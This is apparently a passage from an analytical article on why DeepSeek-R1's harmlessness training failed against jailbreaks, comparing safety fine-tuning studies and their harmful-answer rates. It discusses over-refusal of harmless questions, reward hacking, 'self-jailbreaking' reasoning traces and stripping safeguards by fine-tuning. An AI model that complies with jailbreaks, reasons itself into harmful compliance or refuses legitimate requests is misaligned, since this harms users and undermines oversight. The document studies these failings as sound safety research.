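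The size of the harmlessness stage alone is therefore not a convincing explanation for the weakness. Examples better suited to R1 could have made even a short stage more effective, while training for longer on the same questions might have achieved little.

### Did the stage leave out jailbreaks?

DeepSeek has not disclosed whether its harmlessness questions included any jailbreaks. The 50 examples in Yong and Bach's experiment were all direct requests, so their results show how far training on direct requests carries over to jailbreaks. The table gives the share of harmful answers. The Llama model in it, which the researchers call "Distilled-Llama-8B", is their own, not DeepSeek's similarly named distilled model.

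| Test | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama 8B | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, direct | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| StrongREJECT, three types of attack | 85–92% | 14–17% | 87–94% | 14–17% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

Training on direct requests also gave both models considerable protection against jailbreaks. So even if R1's harmlessness questions were all direct requests, good training on them should have kept its unsafe rate under jailbreaks below 86%.

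But the protection was incomplete, and more examples of the same kind hardly improved it. Using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples instead of 50 lowered the Llama model's rate on WildJailbreak from 24.6% to 21.4%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety training needs to include attacks as well as plain harmful requests.

This explanation fits R1's results best of the four. R1 handled 70% to 75% of direct requests safely in two separate tests but failed against most jailbreaks, and it resisted them no better than a distilled model that had not gone through the harmlessness stage. DeepSeek could settle the matter by publishing a breakdown of its 12,000 questions, though the presence of jailbreaks in the set would not prove that R1 had learned from them.

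### Was reinforcement learning the wrong method?

In *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models*, Parmar and Govindarajulu (2025), who work for AIShield, an AI security business backed by Bosch, blame the use of reinforcement learning to make the model harmless. They argue that a model can learn to satisfy the reward while still producing harmful content, and that what it learns may not extend to new kinds of request. They recommend combining reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked examples.

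Both concerns are reasonable, and the second is close to the idea that R1 learned to refuse direct requests but not jailbreaks. However, the paper supports them by citing other work rather than by measuring R1. It also criticises DeepSeek for relying on fixed rules to reward harmlessness and suggests neural reward models instead. DeepSeek had already stated in its January paper that it used reward models for this. It had also combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, though it may not have included enough safety examples.

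Parmar and Govindarajulu also claim that distillation preserves harmlessness and that the distilled models beat other open models on harmlessness benchmarks. Huawei's later results contradict this.

A comparison by Yong and Bach suggests that reinforcement learning can teach models to refuse harmful requests well. The table gives the share of harmful answers from their Llama model and from models trained with four other methods. SafeChain here is a training dataset by Jiang and colleagues. DAPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to the one DeepSeek used, and RECAP uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to recover from flawed reasoning.

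| Training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 50 STAR-1 examples | 8.1% | 24.6% |
| All of STAR-1 | 7.8% | 21.4% |
| SafeChain | 22.3% | 47.0% |
| DAPO | 3.2% | 27.1% |
| RECAP | 0.3% | 11.3% |

The two reinforcement learning methods had the lowest rates on direct requests, and RECAP also had the lowest rate on jailbreaks. The training data seems to matter more than whether a model learns by imitation or by reward. The SafeChain result shows that adding safety examples does not guarantee strong refusals.

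### What could DeepSeek have done differently?

The most obvious step would have been to add examples of careful safety reasoning to the main fine-tuning set. DeepSeek could have used some of the safe responses it had already collected for the safety reward model, after adding reasoning traces where they were missing. R1 would then have refused more often at the start of the last stage, giving the safety reward more refusals to reinforce.

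OpenAI had already published its work on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules, in December 2024, a month before R1's release. That may have been too late to change R1, but it could have influenced the May update.

Safety training can also work after a reasoning model is finished. According to Yong and Bach, fine-tuning distilled R1 models on STAR-1's 1,000 examples made them safer without reducing their reasoning ability. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports a similar result for its retrained versions of the R1 models, which consistently recognised risks that the originals often missed.

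One example in *RealSafe-R1* illustrates a possible drawback of the retraining. When asked about ways of executing a person, the 32-billion-parameter R1 model listed methods that governments have used or still use, while the retrained model refused. *RealSafe-R1* presents the refusal as an improvement, but a student writing about capital punishment could ask the same question, and an encyclopedia would answer it.

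The main tests in Yong and Bach's repair experiment measured harmful answers and reasoning ability, but not how often the model refused harmless requests. A rate of 4.9% is less impressive if the model also refuses many of those. Ri and colleagues saw this over-refusal when they gave Qwen3-8B further safety training, and DeepSeek had reason to worry about it too, given R1's result on Chinese SimpleQA.

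The added training also did not eliminate the self-jailbreaking. About 37% of the retrained s1.1 model's safe responses still contained a justification for complying somewhere in the trace, but the model had become less likely to act on it. For a model like R1, whose trace is visible to users, developers would need to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

These repairs also involved much smaller models than the full R1. The repairs make it likely that DeepSeek could have reduced R1's harmful answers at modest cost, especially to direct requests, but they don't show how large the reduction would have been under determined attack.

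Because R1's weights are open, even a much better harmlessness stage would protect only unmodified copies. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that further fine-tuning can compromise a public model's built-in protections. In February 2025 the research organisation FAR.AI reported that fine-tuning could strip the safeguards from both R1 and leading closed models.
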